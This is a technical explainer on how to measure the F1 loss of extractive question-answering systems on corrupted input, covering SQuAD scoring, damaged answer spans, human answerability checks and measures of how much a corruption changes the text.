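# Measuring how much F1 question-answering systems lose on corrupted input, and comparing corruption methods by severity

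## Extractive question answering, the F1 score and corrupted input

In extractive question answering, a system receives a question and a passage and answers by marking the start and end of a stretch of words in the passage. Because every answer is a piece of the passage, a program can grade thousands of answers by comparing words. The usual grade is F1, which measures the overlap between the words the system picked and the words of the correct answer. Clean encyclopedia text is a fairly easy test. In practice, people mistype questions, and speech recognition and scanning introduce errors, so evaluators also corrupt the input on purpose and report how many F1 points a system loses.

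### The task and its standard dataset

The standard test bed is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Crowdworkers read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, wrote up to five questions on each paragraph and highlighted the answers in the text, producing 107,785 questions with answers. They could not copy and paste from the paragraph, and the instructions urged them to use their own words, so a question often phrases a fact differently from the passage.

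One of the passages describes the campus of the University of Notre Dame, including a grotto that replicates one at Lourdes, where "the Virgin Mary reputedly appeared to Saint Bernadette Soubirous in 1858". *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2019) uses this sentence as an illustration. The question is "To whom did the Virgin Mary allegedly appear in 1858 in Lourdes France?" and the answer span is "Saint Bernadette Soubirous". In the copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, the record for this question holds those three words and the number 515, the character position at which they begin. Any edit that changes the length of the text before the answer makes that number wrong.

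SQuAD 1.1, the version in common use, has 87,599 training questions, 10,570 development questions and 9,533 test questions. The organisers keep the test questions private, so anyone who wants to alter the text has to use the development set. The dataset is old but still used. *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026), for example, includes the same Notre Dame passage as a sample, though there a language model writes the short answer instead of selecting it from the passage.

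By 2020, the best question-answering systems had matched people on clean text. In 2016, the best system of Rajpurkar and colleagues reached an F1 of 51.0, compared with 86.8 for people. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) listed a system called XLNet at 95.1, level with the score they got by answering questions themselves. Clean scores this close to the maximum do little to distinguish the best systems from one another.

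SQuAD 2.0, introduced in *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018), made the task harder by adding 53,775 questions that the passage does not answer. Crowdworkers wrote them so that the passage still contained something of the right type. One passage mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it and, right after it, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the treaty's name. A system that looks only for the nearest name of a law will return the Act, when it should return nothing.

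### Computing F1

The calculation for a single system runs as follows.

1. Normalise the prediction and the reference answer: put both in lower case, delete punctuation, delete the words "a", "an" and "the", and remove surplus spaces.
2. Count the words that the two texts share. Call this number c. A word that occurs twice in both texts counts twice.
3. Divide c by the number of words in the prediction, m, to get precision P. Divide c by the number of words in the reference answer, n, to get recall R.
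4. Take the harmonic mean, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which simplifies to 2c / (m + n). If the texts share no word, F1 is 0.
5. Where a question has several reference answers, repeat the calculation for each and keep the best score.
6. Average over all questions and multiply by 100.

Suppose a system answers the Lourdes question with "Bernadette Soubirous". Both words are in the reference answer, so precision is 1. The reference answer has three words, so recall is 2/3. F1 is 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.8. The companion measure, exact match (EM), is 0 because it gives credit only when the normalised prediction is identical to a reference answer. Extra words also lower F1. The answer "to Saint Bernadette Soubirous in 1858" has six words, three of them correct, so precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

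Taking the best score over several references reduces the effect of disagreements about exactly which words belong in an answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two extra answers for every development and test question, and found that people mostly differed over inessential words, such as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Those two answers have an F1 of 0.67 when scored against each other. If both are references, a system can return either and score 1.

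The code documents normalisation more fully than the papers do. The 2016 paper mentions punctuation and articles but not lower-casing, which appears in the official script (Naver, a Korean internet company, hosts a copy). AllenNLP's *squad* module takes its functions from the SQuAD 2.0 script and normalises text in the same way. Scoring code on Hugging Face also shows the rule about repeated words, whereas the formal definition in Miller and colleagues treats each answer as a set. The script deletes hyphens without leaving a space, which can affect scores on corrupted text. For example, "second-largest" becomes "secondlargest", so a system that returns "second largest" because the hyphen is missing from its passage shares no word with that reference and scores 0.

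Systems that make different kinds of errors can also have the same average F1. A system can score 80 over a whole test set by answering four in five questions perfectly and scoring zero on the rest, or by being slightly off on every question. Reporting EM next to F1 gives some indication of which happened.

On the unanswerable questions of SQuAD 2.0, a system scores 1 on both F1 and EM if it abstains and 0 if it gives any other response. A program that always abstains gets a test F1 of 48.9, because 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions have no answer. Sugawara and colleagues saw the same effect when they deleted every word of every question. Their system, the pre-trained language model BERT-large, abstained on every question and still scored 50.1 on the SQuAD 2.0 development set. With the same deletion it scored 12.0 on SQuAD 1.1, where systems cannot abstain. A corruption that makes a system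 abstain can therefore look mild on SQuAD 2.0, so it is safer to report scores on the answerable questions separately.

### What counts as corruption

Corrupting the test input means altering it by a rule that does not depend on the system being tested, such as deleting one word in ten at random. The corruption is applied after the system has been trained. Each corrupted question has an uncorrupted version with the same correct answer, unless the corruption has altered the answer itself.

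The clearest definition of corruption robustness comes from image recognition. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) evaluates classifiers on photographs altered with noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions. It defines corruption robustness as E_c[P(f(c(x)) = y)], the probability that classifier f gives the right label y to an image x after corruption c, averaged over corruptions, with each weighted by roughly how often it occurs in the world. Adversarial robustness is instead the classifier's lowest accuracy under small changes chosen specifically for it, within a fixed size limit.

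In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang published a method for testing question-answering systems by adding a distracting sentence to the passage. It has two versions, both of which Miller and colleagues ran on their collection of SQuAD systems. For each question, the method generates up to five candidate sentences. In the version called AddSent, the evaluator tries all of them on the system and keeps whichever gives the lowest score. In AddOneSent, the evaluator picks one at random. AddSent is an attack and AddOneSent is a corruption, although they differ only in how the sentence is chosen. Two systems may therefore face different passages under AddSent, while AddOneSent can give both the same passages.

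Authors do not use these terms consistently. The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) discusses synthetic changes to the input in general under the heading of adversarial attacks. How an evaluator chose the edits is more informative than what the paper calls them.

Changing the source of the text is different from corrupting it. Miller and colleagues repeated the SQuAD procedure on new material and tested more than 100 systems on it. Average F1 fell by 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, while the researchers' own scores when they answered the questions fell by at most 3.0. Because the questions were new as well as the texts, these drops are differences between averages on separate sets of questions, and individual answers can't be compared with answers to the same questions on a clean version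 of the text.

Finally, someone may alter the training data, either maliciously, which is called data poisoning, or by adding damaged text to make the system more robust. Both change the system itself, and the effect can be large. When Sugawara and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence of the SQuAD 1.1 passages, BERT-large scored 62.1 if trained on normal text and 82.4 if trained on shuffled text. When they replaced function words such as "the" and "of" with a placeholder, the corresponding scores were 80.7 and 85.4. Training on corrupted text therefore reduced the gap between the two corruptions from 18.6 points to 3.0, with no change in the test text. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions used for testing and ask researchers to declare it if they do. Declaring it seems a reasonable minimum here too.

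### The main families

Wang and colleagues sort changes to text by whether they affect characters, words or sentences. Errors from speech recognition and scanning fit that scheme badly because they are defined by the machine that made them.

| Family | What happens to the text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Letters change places, vanish or turn into others | "appeared" becomes "appaered" |
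| Word | Whole words vanish or give way to others | "appeared to Saint Bernadette" becomes "appeared Saint Bernadette" |
| Word order | The same words stand in a new order | "the Virgin Mary reputedly appeared" becomes "reputedly the appeared Mary Virgin" |
| Inserted text | The passage gains a distracting sentence | "The archangel Michael allegedly appeared to Jeanne Dubois in 1912 in Calais." |
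| Speech recognition | A recogniser transcribes the passage from audio | "area" becomes "harry" |
| Scanned text | Character recognition misreads a printed page | "modern" becomes "modem" |

These examples are invented except "harry", which comes from *Spoken SQuAD* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2018). Li and colleagues used one program to read SQuAD passages aloud and a speech recogniser to transcribe the recordings, and left the questions as written text. The recogniser's word error rate, roughly the number of wrong, missing and extra words per hundred spoken, was 22.73% on the test passages. In one passage about the San Bernardino area, it transcribed "area" as "harry". The question asked who considers Los Angeles County to be a separate metropolitan area. The correct answer, the United States Census Bureau, was well away from the error and was transcribed correctly, but one system answered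 "riverside san bernardino harry", which scored an F1 of 0. Li and colleagues suggest that "who" led the system to look for a person's name, and that "harry" was the nearest one.

### Two comparisons

An evaluator who applies a corruption at several strengths can draw a degradation curve by plotting F1 against strength, starting from clean input. Li and colleagues came close to one by adding white noise to their recordings. For BiDAF, a question-answering system of that period, F1 was 57.6 at a word error rate of 22.73%, 43.2 at 44.22% and 33.2 at 54.82%. The system lost about 0.67 F1 points for each extra point of word error between the first two readings and about 0.94 between the last two, so the curve steepens. The clean starting point is missing, because the 57.6 matches the score of a BiDAF version trained on transcripts, for which Li and colleagues give no clean F1. Their clean figure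 of 69.9 belongs to a BiDAF trained on ordinary text, so adding it to the curve would combine results from two different systems.

Curves and drops of this sort can serve to compare systems or to compare corruption methods. To ask which system is more robust, the evaluator fixes the corruption and varies the system. Li and colleagues did this with five systems, all trained on ordinary text, using the 5,351 questions whose answers survived transcription:

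| System | Clean F1 | F1 on transcripts | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 69.90 | 50.90 | 19.00 |
| R-NET | 76.20 | 58.68 | 17.52 |
| Mnemonic Reader | 73.35 | 52.87 | 20.48 |
| Dr.QA | 73.74 | 54.51 | 19.23 |
| FusionNet | 79.51 | 60.06 | 19.45 |

R-NET lost the fewest points. FusionNet lost almost two more but still gave better answers on the transcripts, so it would suit a buyer with a noisy microphone better. The comparison is sound whichever of the two is considered more robust, because all five systems read the same words.

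To ask which corruption is more harmful, the evaluator fixes the system and varies the corruption. The SQuAD 1.1 results of Sugawara and colleagues can be read this way, with BERT-large trained on normal text and a clean F1 of 91.5:

| Corruption | F1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences of the passage in random order | 90.3 | 1.2 |
| Function words of the passage replaced by a placeholder | 80.7 | 10.8 |
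| Words shuffled within each sentence | 62.1 | 29.4 |
| Words shuffled across the whole passage | 35.9 | 55.6 |
| All question words deleted | 12.0 | 79.5 |

They instead used the system to study what a reader must do to answer the questions. Their results show how much the harm depends on the dataset. Shuffling the sentences at random barely lowered the model's score on SQuAD 1.1, where more than 90% of the questions need only one sentence, according to an earlier study they cite. On HotpotQA, which has longer passages, the same shuffle lowered the same model's score by 9.9 points.

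Comparing corruption methods, unlike comparing systems, also requires a common measure of the methods' strength. BERT-large lost nearly three times as many points when the words within sentences were shuffled as when the function words were removed, but shuffling disturbed words of every kind, not only function words. Without a common measure, it is unclear whether shuffling is the more harmful method or Sugawara and colleagues merely applied it more heavily.

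## Choosing what to corrupt while keeping the answer scoreable

An evaluator has to decide whether to corrupt the question or the passage before deciding how heavily to corrupt it. The intended use often determines the choice. People mistype questions into a search box, whereas someone searching scanned newspapers types a clean question about a damaged page. Each choice causes a different scoring problem. A corrupted question keeps its correct answer but may no longer make clear what the person wanted to know. A corrupted passage may contain a damaged answer, or no answer at all.

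### Question or passage

Satheesh, Beckh and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of the German Extractive Question Answering Task*, tried corrupting the passage and corrupting the question. They ran eight publicly available models on the 2,204 test questions of GermanQuAD, a German dataset built from Wikipedia passages, and altered up to four characters or words at a time. In the passage, they altered only words that do not occur in the correct answer. The table shows the effect of deletion on F1, as a percentage of each model's clean score. "P" stands for the passage and "Q" for the question.

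| Model | Clean F1 | One character, P | One character, Q | One word, P | One word, Q | Four words, P | Four words, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELECTRA-base | 72.2 | -0.5 | -4.6 | -0.9 | -8.2 | -0.6 | -49.5 |
| GELECTRA-base, distilled | 73.4 | -0.5 | -2.2 | -0.1 | -6.7 | -0.9 | -46.4 |
| GELECTRA-large | 79.3 | -0.8 | -0.9 | -0.8 | -6.6 | -1.4 | -43.8 |
| GELECTRA-large, trained on MLQA | 71.6 | -0.3 | -0.8 | -0.3 | -6.7 | -0.9 | -44.2 |
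| ELECTRA-base | 71.1 | -0.7 | -6.9 | -0.3 | -9.3 | -1.3 | -49.6 |
| Multilingual BERT | 68.0 | -1.7 | -3.7 | -0.6 | -9.9 | -1.5 | -50.4 |
| XLM-RoBERTa (deepset) | 66.3 | -1.4 | -4.5 | -0.8 | -10.3 | -1.6 | -53.1 |
| XLM-RoBERTa (IProject) | 68.6 | -1.2 | -5.4 | -0.9 | -11.1 | -2.5 | -52.3 |

Every model lost more F1 when the question was corrupted than when the passage was. Deleting one character from a random word in the passage lowered F1 by 0.3 to 1.7%, while doing the same in the question lowered it by 0.8 to 6.9%. The largest loss, for ELECTRA-base, was about 4.9 F1 points. GELECTRA-large lost nearly the same amount in both cases, and a clear gap appeared only under heavier damage. With up to four characters deleted, it lost 0.8% when the damage was in the passage and 3.3% when it was in the question.

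The passage figures are less certain than the question figures. Satheesh and colleagues repeated four of their tests 25 times with new random choices, and all four altered the question, by deleting a character, inserting a character, inserting punctuation or deleting a word. They ran every other test once. On average over the eight models, deleting a whole word from the passage lowered the score by 0.6%, while deleting a single character lowered it by 0.9%. Deleting a word should do more damage than deleting a character, so differences of this size are probably mostly chance.

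The two columns for "one character" also describe corruptions of unequal strength. The Lourdes question from SQuAD has 71 characters and 13 words, and the answer begins at character 515 of its passage. Deleting one character therefore removes 1.4% of the question but less than 0.2% of the passage. Deleting four words removes almost a third of the question. Satheesh and colleagues suggest that questions are more sensitive because they are short and most of their words matter. This is plausible, since much of a passage is irrelevant to any one question. But they did not delete the same share of both texts, which would be necessary to show that questions are more fragile at equal strength.

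The choice of words to corrupt also matters. Satheesh and colleagues expected verbs to be especially important and tested them separately, but deleting a verb from the question lowered every model's score less than deleting a random word did (4.6 to 6.8%, against 6.6 to 11.1%). Some questions may have had no word that their software recognised as a verb. Names are probably more important. *HeySQuAD* (2023), a dataset of spoken questions, counts errors in 100 transcribed questions, 44 of which contained proper nouns or technical words. Speech recognition got those words wrong in 31 of the 44 when people read the questions aloud and in 29 when a machine did. Random deletion is a poor substitute for speech recognition errors because it is as likely to remove "in" as "Lourdes".

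Simulated typing errors on a German keyboard, which affected several characters in several words of the question, lowered F1 by 14% to 36%. Repeating a word had almost no effect, and translating the question into English and back lowered F1 by 4% to 6%. Satheesh and colleagues ranked the models over all the tests with different numbers of characters by giving each model penalty points according to the size of each change. The two versions of GELECTRA-large did best, with 18 points each. The distilled model's four scores (11, 7, 7 and 7) add up to 32, but the printed total is 38, which moves it from second-worst to worst.

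### When the corruption damages the answer

Corrupting the passage can make a correct answer span look wrong. If the corruption misspells the answer, an extractive system can only return the misspelling, which the official script compares with the clean reference answer.

In *Contextual Breach*, Saadat, Asad and Ishmam (2024) corrupted only the SQuAD passages and printed some of the resulting answers. These five answers come from DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, under the study's heaviest character deletion. The F1 scores are calculated here with the standard rules, because Saadat et al. graded answers by the similarity of their vector representations.

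| Correct answer | Output | Shared words | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Mac Plus | Mac Ps | mac | 0.50 |
| high voltage | hg voltag | none | 0 |
| Mac OS 8 | Mc O 8 | 8 | 0.33 |
| MacWrite and MacPaint | MacWrite a acPaint | macwrite | 0.40 |
| GUIs in general | U i general | general | 0.33 |

DeBERTa seems to have found the right place all five times, yet its average F1 is 0.31 and its exact match is 0. The scores also depend partly on chance. In the fourth row, the corruption reduced "and" to "a", which the script deletes as an article. That leaves two words in the output instead of three and raises the score from 0.33 to 0.40.

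A real mistake can get the same score as "hg voltag". Where the correct answer was "The Mac Plus", the smaller model DistilBERT returned "macinosh i aple", evidently from somewhere else in the passage, and this also scores 0. Saadat and colleagues conclude that the models could not recognise or reconstruct words with missing characters. These outputs are weak evidence for that conclusion, because an extractive model cannot reconstruct a word, however well it has understood the passage.

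Li and colleagues described the same problem for transcribed speech. Most answers are names, which are often missing from a speech recogniser's vocabulary, so a system can select exactly the right words of the transcript and still score zero.

### Four remedies and their costs

Satheesh and colleagues left the answer untouched, which allows the evaluator to use the official script unchanged. At high corruption rates, though, the answer may stand out as the only clean stretch in a damaged passage. If each word outside a three-word answer is damaged independently with probability p, any three-word stretch outside the answer stays clean with probability (1 − p)³. A 120-word passage then has, on average, about 82 such clean stretches at a rate of 10%, 14 at 50% and 0.1 at 90%. Satheesh and colleagues altered at most four words, far too few for this to matter.

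An evaluator who needs high corruption rates can run the system on the corrupted passages without the questions to check whether the clean stretch helps it guess. When Sugawara and colleagues gave BERT-large clean SQuAD 1.1 passages without questions, it scored 12.0. A clearly higher score on corrupted passages would mean that the clean stretch was helping.

Li and colleagues kept only the questions whose answers still appeared in their transcripts, and calculated clean F1 on the same questions. This left only 5,351 of the 10,570 development questions, just over half. The remaining questions are unlikely to be typical, because speech recognisers transcribe common words more accurately than rare names.

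Long answers are also more likely to be corrupted than short ones. If a corruption damages 30% of words at random, 70% of one-word answers survive but only 17% of five-word answers do. A degradation curve drawn from the questions that survive at each rate would therefore compare different sets of questions. It is better to use only the questions whose answers survive at every rate and under every method. The program should also check the answer at its original place in the passage. A date such as "1858" may occur twice, and a simple search will find the second one after the corruption has destroyed the first.

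**Mapping the position back to the clean passage.** While corrupting the passage, the program records which clean word each corrupted word came from. When the system selects "hg voltag", the program looks up the two positions, finds "high voltage" and scores that, for an F1 of 1. All five of DeBERTa's answers above would also score 1 if they come from the right places. The evaluator can keep every question and corrupt the answers along with the rest of the passage. However, the score measures whether the system found the answer, and a user would still have received "hg voltag". The method also requires a system that reports positions, not only text.

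Li and colleagues did something similar with time. They worked out when the correct answer was spoken in the recording, then divided the time it shared with the system's answer by the total time the two covered. An answer that includes all of a two-second correct answer plus one extra second scores 2/3. As they added noise to the recordings, BiDAF's score on this measure fell by 40%, from 0.377 to 0.226, and its F1 fell by 42%. The two measures have different scales, but the similar falls suggest that the added loss came mainly from BiDAF choosing the wrong part of the recording more often, not from misspelled answers.

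**Accepting the corrupted answer.** The evaluator can instead add the text now at the answer's position to the list of references, so that "hg voltag" counts as correct. This works for systems that return only text. Each reference needs its own corrupted version, which means about three per question in GermanQuAD. Because unreadable answers can then count as correct, the evaluator can't tell from the score whether the output would be useful to a reader.

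For spelling errors, the best choice seems to be mapping the predicted answer back to the original text before scoring it, and reporting ordinary F1 as well. The gap between the two scores shows how much of the loss comes from damaged answer words. Deletion and reordering are harder to score because the answer may no longer be a continuous span in the corrupted text.

| Remedy | Whole words deleted | Words reordered |
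|---|---|---|
| Leave the answer untouched | Works, after recalculating the answer's position | Fails unless the answer also stays together |
| Keep surviving answers | Works at low rates | Leaves little except one-word answers |
| Map the position back | Fails if the whole answer has gone | Fails, because neighbouring words come from scattered places |
| Accept the corrupted answer | Fails if the whole answer has gone | Fails, because the answer's words are scattered |

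Partial deletion also makes it unclear how to map a prediction back to the original text. If "Bernadette" is deleted from "Saint Bernadette Soubirous", a system can select only "Saint Soubirous". Mapping the two words separately gives an F1 of 0.8. Mapping the start and end and taking everything between them gives an F1 of 1, because the mapped answer includes a word the system never received. The evaluator has to choose one rule and state it.

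A full shuffle rarely leaves a multi-word answer intact, so it is impractical to wait for one that does. In a passage of 120 different words, the chance that three particular words end up next to each other in the right order is 1 in 14,280.

Sugawara and colleagues avoided both difficulties by changing the corruption. They replaced deleted words with a placeholder, which keeps every position the same but also marks where words are missing, so it is not quite the same as deletion. For shuffling, they cut the passage into segments as long as the answer and shuffled the segments, which kept the answer in one piece.

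Because the segments are as long as the answer, a longer answer leaves the passage less disordered. With a one-word answer, every word moves separately. With a three-word answer, a 120-word passage becomes 40 segments, and about two-thirds of neighbouring word pairs stay together. With a six-word answer, more than four-fifths do. BERT-large's F1 of 35.9 on fully shuffled passages is therefore an average over shuffles of quite different strength. Using segments of one fixed length and moving the answer as a single block would avoid this problem, although a long answer would then stand out among the shorter segments.

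### Checking that people can still answer

Even when the answer is well protected, F1 may fall because the system is fragile or because the corruption has removed what anyone would need to answer. The German results include likely examples of both. Putting the question in capitals, which a person can read without trouble, lowered the F1 of ELECTRA-base, which ignores capitalization, by 0.1%, but lowered that of multilingual BERT by 89.5%, which shows a weakness in that model. Deleting four words lowered every model's F1 by 44 to 53%, but it may also have made questions unanswerable. For example, deleting four words from one question in the paper, "In welcher deutschen Stadt wird der seillose Aufzug getestet?" (In which German city is the ropeless lift being tested?), could leave "In welcher Stadt wird der" (In which city is the), which nobody could answer. Satheesh and colleagues acknowledge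 that deletion can change the meaning and that they did not check the corrupted texts by hand.

The direct way to check whether corrupted items are still answerable is to give them to people. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) did this in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*. They replaced SQuAD passages with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history and kept only questions whose reference answers were all still in the text. They then took 210 cases in which at least one model had answered correctly on the original passage and failed on the edited one. Two annotators, with a third settling disagreements, judged that a person could still find the correct answer in 86% of these cases.

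Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.77. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share expected if each kept their own proportion of yes and no answers but assigned them at random. The correction for chance is large when most items get the same verdict. If both annotators say yes to 86% of items, they would agree on 76% by chance (0.86² + 0.14²). A kappa of 0.77 then corresponds to actual agreement on about 94% of items. Low agreement would suggest that the corrupted texts were borderline or the instructions unclear, and either would make the 86% less reliable.

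Wu and colleagues checked only failures, so their figure measures how many failures were the models' fault. It doesn't measure what share of the whole corrupted test set was still answerable, because questions that no person can answer are likely to be more common among the failures. To estimate that share, the evaluator has to draw items at random, whether or not a system got them right. A sample of 210 gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points if the share is 86%.

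Ratings of how natural a text looks do not show whether a corruption has changed the answer. For *TextFlint*, a toolkit for corrupting text, Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021) had three people rate 100 pairs of original and altered texts for each method and task, from 1 to 5 for plausibility and grammaticality. On reading-comprehension texts, simulated scanning errors, which a person can usually read through, lowered grammaticality from 3.76 to 3.41. Replacing words with their opposites lowered it only to 3.64, even though this can reverse the fact that the question asks about.

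A workable check for each method and each severity level goes as follows.

1. Draw items at random from the corrupted test set, and mix in some uncorrupted ones, because people also miss questions on clean text.
2. Ask two people to mark the answer in the passage or to say that they cannot tell. Nobody should see both versions of the same item.
3. Compare the marked position with the position of the correct answer, so that a misspelled answer does not count against them, and ask a third person to settle disagreements.
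4. Report the sample size, the agreement and the share of items that people could not answer, separately for clean and corrupted text.

The last figure also limits how much of the F1 drop can come from unanswerable questions. No question can lose more than its full score, so if people can't answer 10% of the corrupted questions, those questions account for at most 10 of the F1 points lost. In that case, a system that drops by 30 points has lost at least 20 on questions people could still answer.

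## Measuring how much a corruption changes the text

A paper might report that a system lost 8 F1 points at "10% noise". The 10% is a nominal rate, the setting the evaluator gave the corruption program. It could be a percentage of questions, words or letters, and the program may have changed less text than that. To interpret the 8-point loss, readers need to know the unit of the rate and how much the text actually changed.

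### What a rate of 10% can mean

A corruption affects some share of the examples, some share of the words in each of those examples and some number of characters in each of those words. Call these e, w and c. If the average word has n letters, the share of all letters in the test set that change is

e × w × c / n

The table applies this to questions of ten words with five letters each. All four rows could appear in a paper as "10%".

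| Meaning of "10%" | Words changed | Letters changed |
|---|---|---|
| One typo in each of 10% of the questions | 1% | 0.2% |
| One letter in each of 10% of the words | 10% | 2% |
| Every letter in 10% of the words | 10% | 10% |
| 10% of the letters, each chosen independently | 41% | 10% |

The share of letters changed differs by a factor of 50 between the first and third rows. The last two rows have the same share of letters changed, but one has four times as many changed words as the other.

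Few programs make all of these quantities explicit. DaCy, a library for processing Danish text, is clearer than most because it has separate settings for the probability of altering a document and the probability of altering a character in it. Setting them to 50% and 10% changes 5% of characters on average, and so does setting them to 100% and 5%, but the first pair leaves half the questions unaltered, so those questions keep their clean F1. In textacy's *Data Augmentation* functions, a single argument can be either a maximum number of changes or a probability, so a reported value of 1 could mean at most one change or a change to every eligible word.

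Limits on the number of changes also make the realised change differ from the nominal rate. By default, nlpaug's function for simulating scanning errors alters 30% of the words and 30% of the characters in each, but never more than ten words. It would alter three or four words of a 13-word question, depending on rounding, but only ten words of a 120-word passage, which is 8% rather than 30%. The same settings would therefore corrupt the question about three or four times as heavily as the passage. LangCheck, an evaluation library that passes its settings on to nlpaug, lowers the default share of characters to 10% and removes the upper limits on both words and characters, so the function can behave differently when called through LangCheck. By default, TextFlint's keyboard-error function skips words of fewer than four letters, which rules out five of the 13 words in the Lourdes question.

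Percentages are especially crude for short questions. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) put typing errors into 10% and 25% of the words in search queries. Their example query, "when does the cannes film festival take place", has eight words. It ends in "take plac" in the 10% version and "takr place" in the 25% version. Both versions have one altered word out of eight, or 12.5%, although the nominal rates differ by a factor of 2.5.

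### Converting between characters and words

Suppose a program changes each character independently with probability p. A word of n letters stays intact only if all its letters do, which has probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the word changes is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

At a rate of 5%, this is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, for a five-letter word and 40% for a ten-letter word.

| Rate per character | Two-letter words changed | Five-letter words changed | Ten-letter words changed |
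|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 36% | 67% | 89% |

In the Lourdes question, a corruption rate of 5% per character changes 2.6 of the 13 words on average, or 20%. It changes "allegedly" 37% of the time and "in" only 10% of the time, whereas picking words at random would change both equally often. Corrupting by character therefore changes long words more often, and these tend to carry more of the meaning.

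The same formula gives the probability that a question is left unchanged. The Lourdes question has 58 characters, not counting spaces and the question mark, so at a 5% rate it is unchanged with probability 0.95^58, or about 5%. At 1%, the probability is 56%. A low rate per character therefore leaves many examples unchanged, even when the program has no setting for the share of examples to corrupt.

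A share of changed words can also be converted to a share of changed letters. If each chosen word gets exactly one altered letter, changing 10% of five-letter words alters 2% of the letters. If letters are altered independently, changing a share q of n-letter words requires altering each letter with probability p = 1 − (1 − q)^(1/n), which is 2.1% in this example. This is slightly more than 2% because two changes sometimes fall in the same word.

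These conversions assume independent errors, but real errors cluster. A stain on a page can ruin a whole word and leave the next ten intact. If a scanner misreads 10% of the letters in a text of five-letter words, the share of damaged words can range from 10% (if every letter in each damaged word is wrong) to 50% (if each damaged word has one wrong letter). Assuming independence gives 41%. For real errors, it is better to count the changed words directly.

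### Measures of realised change

Most counts start from edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the clean text x into the corrupted text y. A program finds it by filling in a table, in which d(i, j) is the distance between the first i characters of x and the first j characters of y:

d(i, j) = min{ d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + [x_i ≠ y_j] }

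The bracket is 1 if the two characters differ and 0 if they match. The edges of the table are d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j, and the last cell holds the edit distance. Dividing this distance by the length of the longer text gives the normalised edit distance, which lies between 0 and 1.

Character error rate divides the same number by the length of the clean text:

CER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / characters in the clean text

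Character error rate (CER) can exceed 100% if the corruption adds a lot of text. Word error rate (WER) is the same calculation with words instead of characters.

Systems such as BERT do not read characters or words directly. They cut text into subword tokens, pieces taken from a fixed vocabulary, with common words usually kept whole and rare ones split. Let N be the number of tokens in the clean text, M the number in the corrupted text, and L the length of the longest sequence of tokens that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. One reasonable definition of the share of tokens changed is

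1 − L / max(N, M)

An example from *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020), an early test of BERT on typing errors, shows how these counts can differ. Its phrase "a subject like this should inspire reaction in its audience" has ten words and 59 characters, including spaces. When a typo turns "inspire" into "inspird", BERT's tokeniser splits it into "ins", "pi" and "rd". The table compares this typo with deleting "inspire" and with swapping "should" and "inspire". The token figures assume that each clean word is a single token.

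| Corruption | Text around the change | Character error rate | Word error rate | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | should inspird reaction | 1.7% | 10% | 25% |
| Deletion | should reaction | 13.6% | 10% | 10% |
| Swap | inspire should reaction | 23.7% | 20% | 10% |

Normalised edit distance equals the character error rate in all three rows because none of the corruptions lengthens the text. The swap is the largest change by characters and the typo the smallest, but the typo is the largest by tokens. The deletion does not rank first in any column, although a person would probably find it the most harmful because it removes the only word for what the subject should do.

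Character error rate treats all characters alike, so it can't distinguish a typo in "the" from one in a date. It also exaggerates the effect of moving a word, which can count as up to one deletion and one insertion per letter even though no letter is lost. Evaluators of scanned text have the same problem when software reads the columns of a page in the wrong order. *Flexible character accuracy measure for reading-order-independent evaluation* (Clausner, Pletschacher and Antonacopoulos, 2020) addresses this by comparing stretches of text wherever they occur. Such a measure should change little under the swap above, so it helps separate misread letters from misplaced text but is unsuitable for measuring shuffling.

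Word error rate counts the nearly readable "inspird" and a deleted "inspire" as one error each. The token measure is closer to what the system receives, but it depends on the tokeniser, so two systems can have different values for the same corrupted text. It also varies among typos of the same size. Sun and colleagues note that "robustnesss", with its extra letter, becomes "robust", "ness" and "s", which keeps both tokens of the clean word, whereas "inspird" keeps none of its clean word's tokens.

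Sun and colleagues suggest that this splitting explains BERT's sensitivity. To test this, they ran the typos on two older sentiment classifiers that do not use BERT's subwords. One typo per sentence lowered BERT's accuracy from 92.9% to 70.3%, but lowered the other two by only about 6 points. However, they had selected the typos for the damage done to BERT, which weakens this evidence.

Two further measures rely on a model instead of a count. Embedding similarity turns each text into a vector, u for the clean text and v for the corrupted one, and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

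similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. Unlike edit distance, the measure can score a paraphrase as a small change. But it may also score a sentence and its negation as close, and the model that produces the vectors may be sensitive to typos.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of T tokens, it is

exp( −(1/T) Σ log q(t_i | t_1, …, t_{i−1}) )

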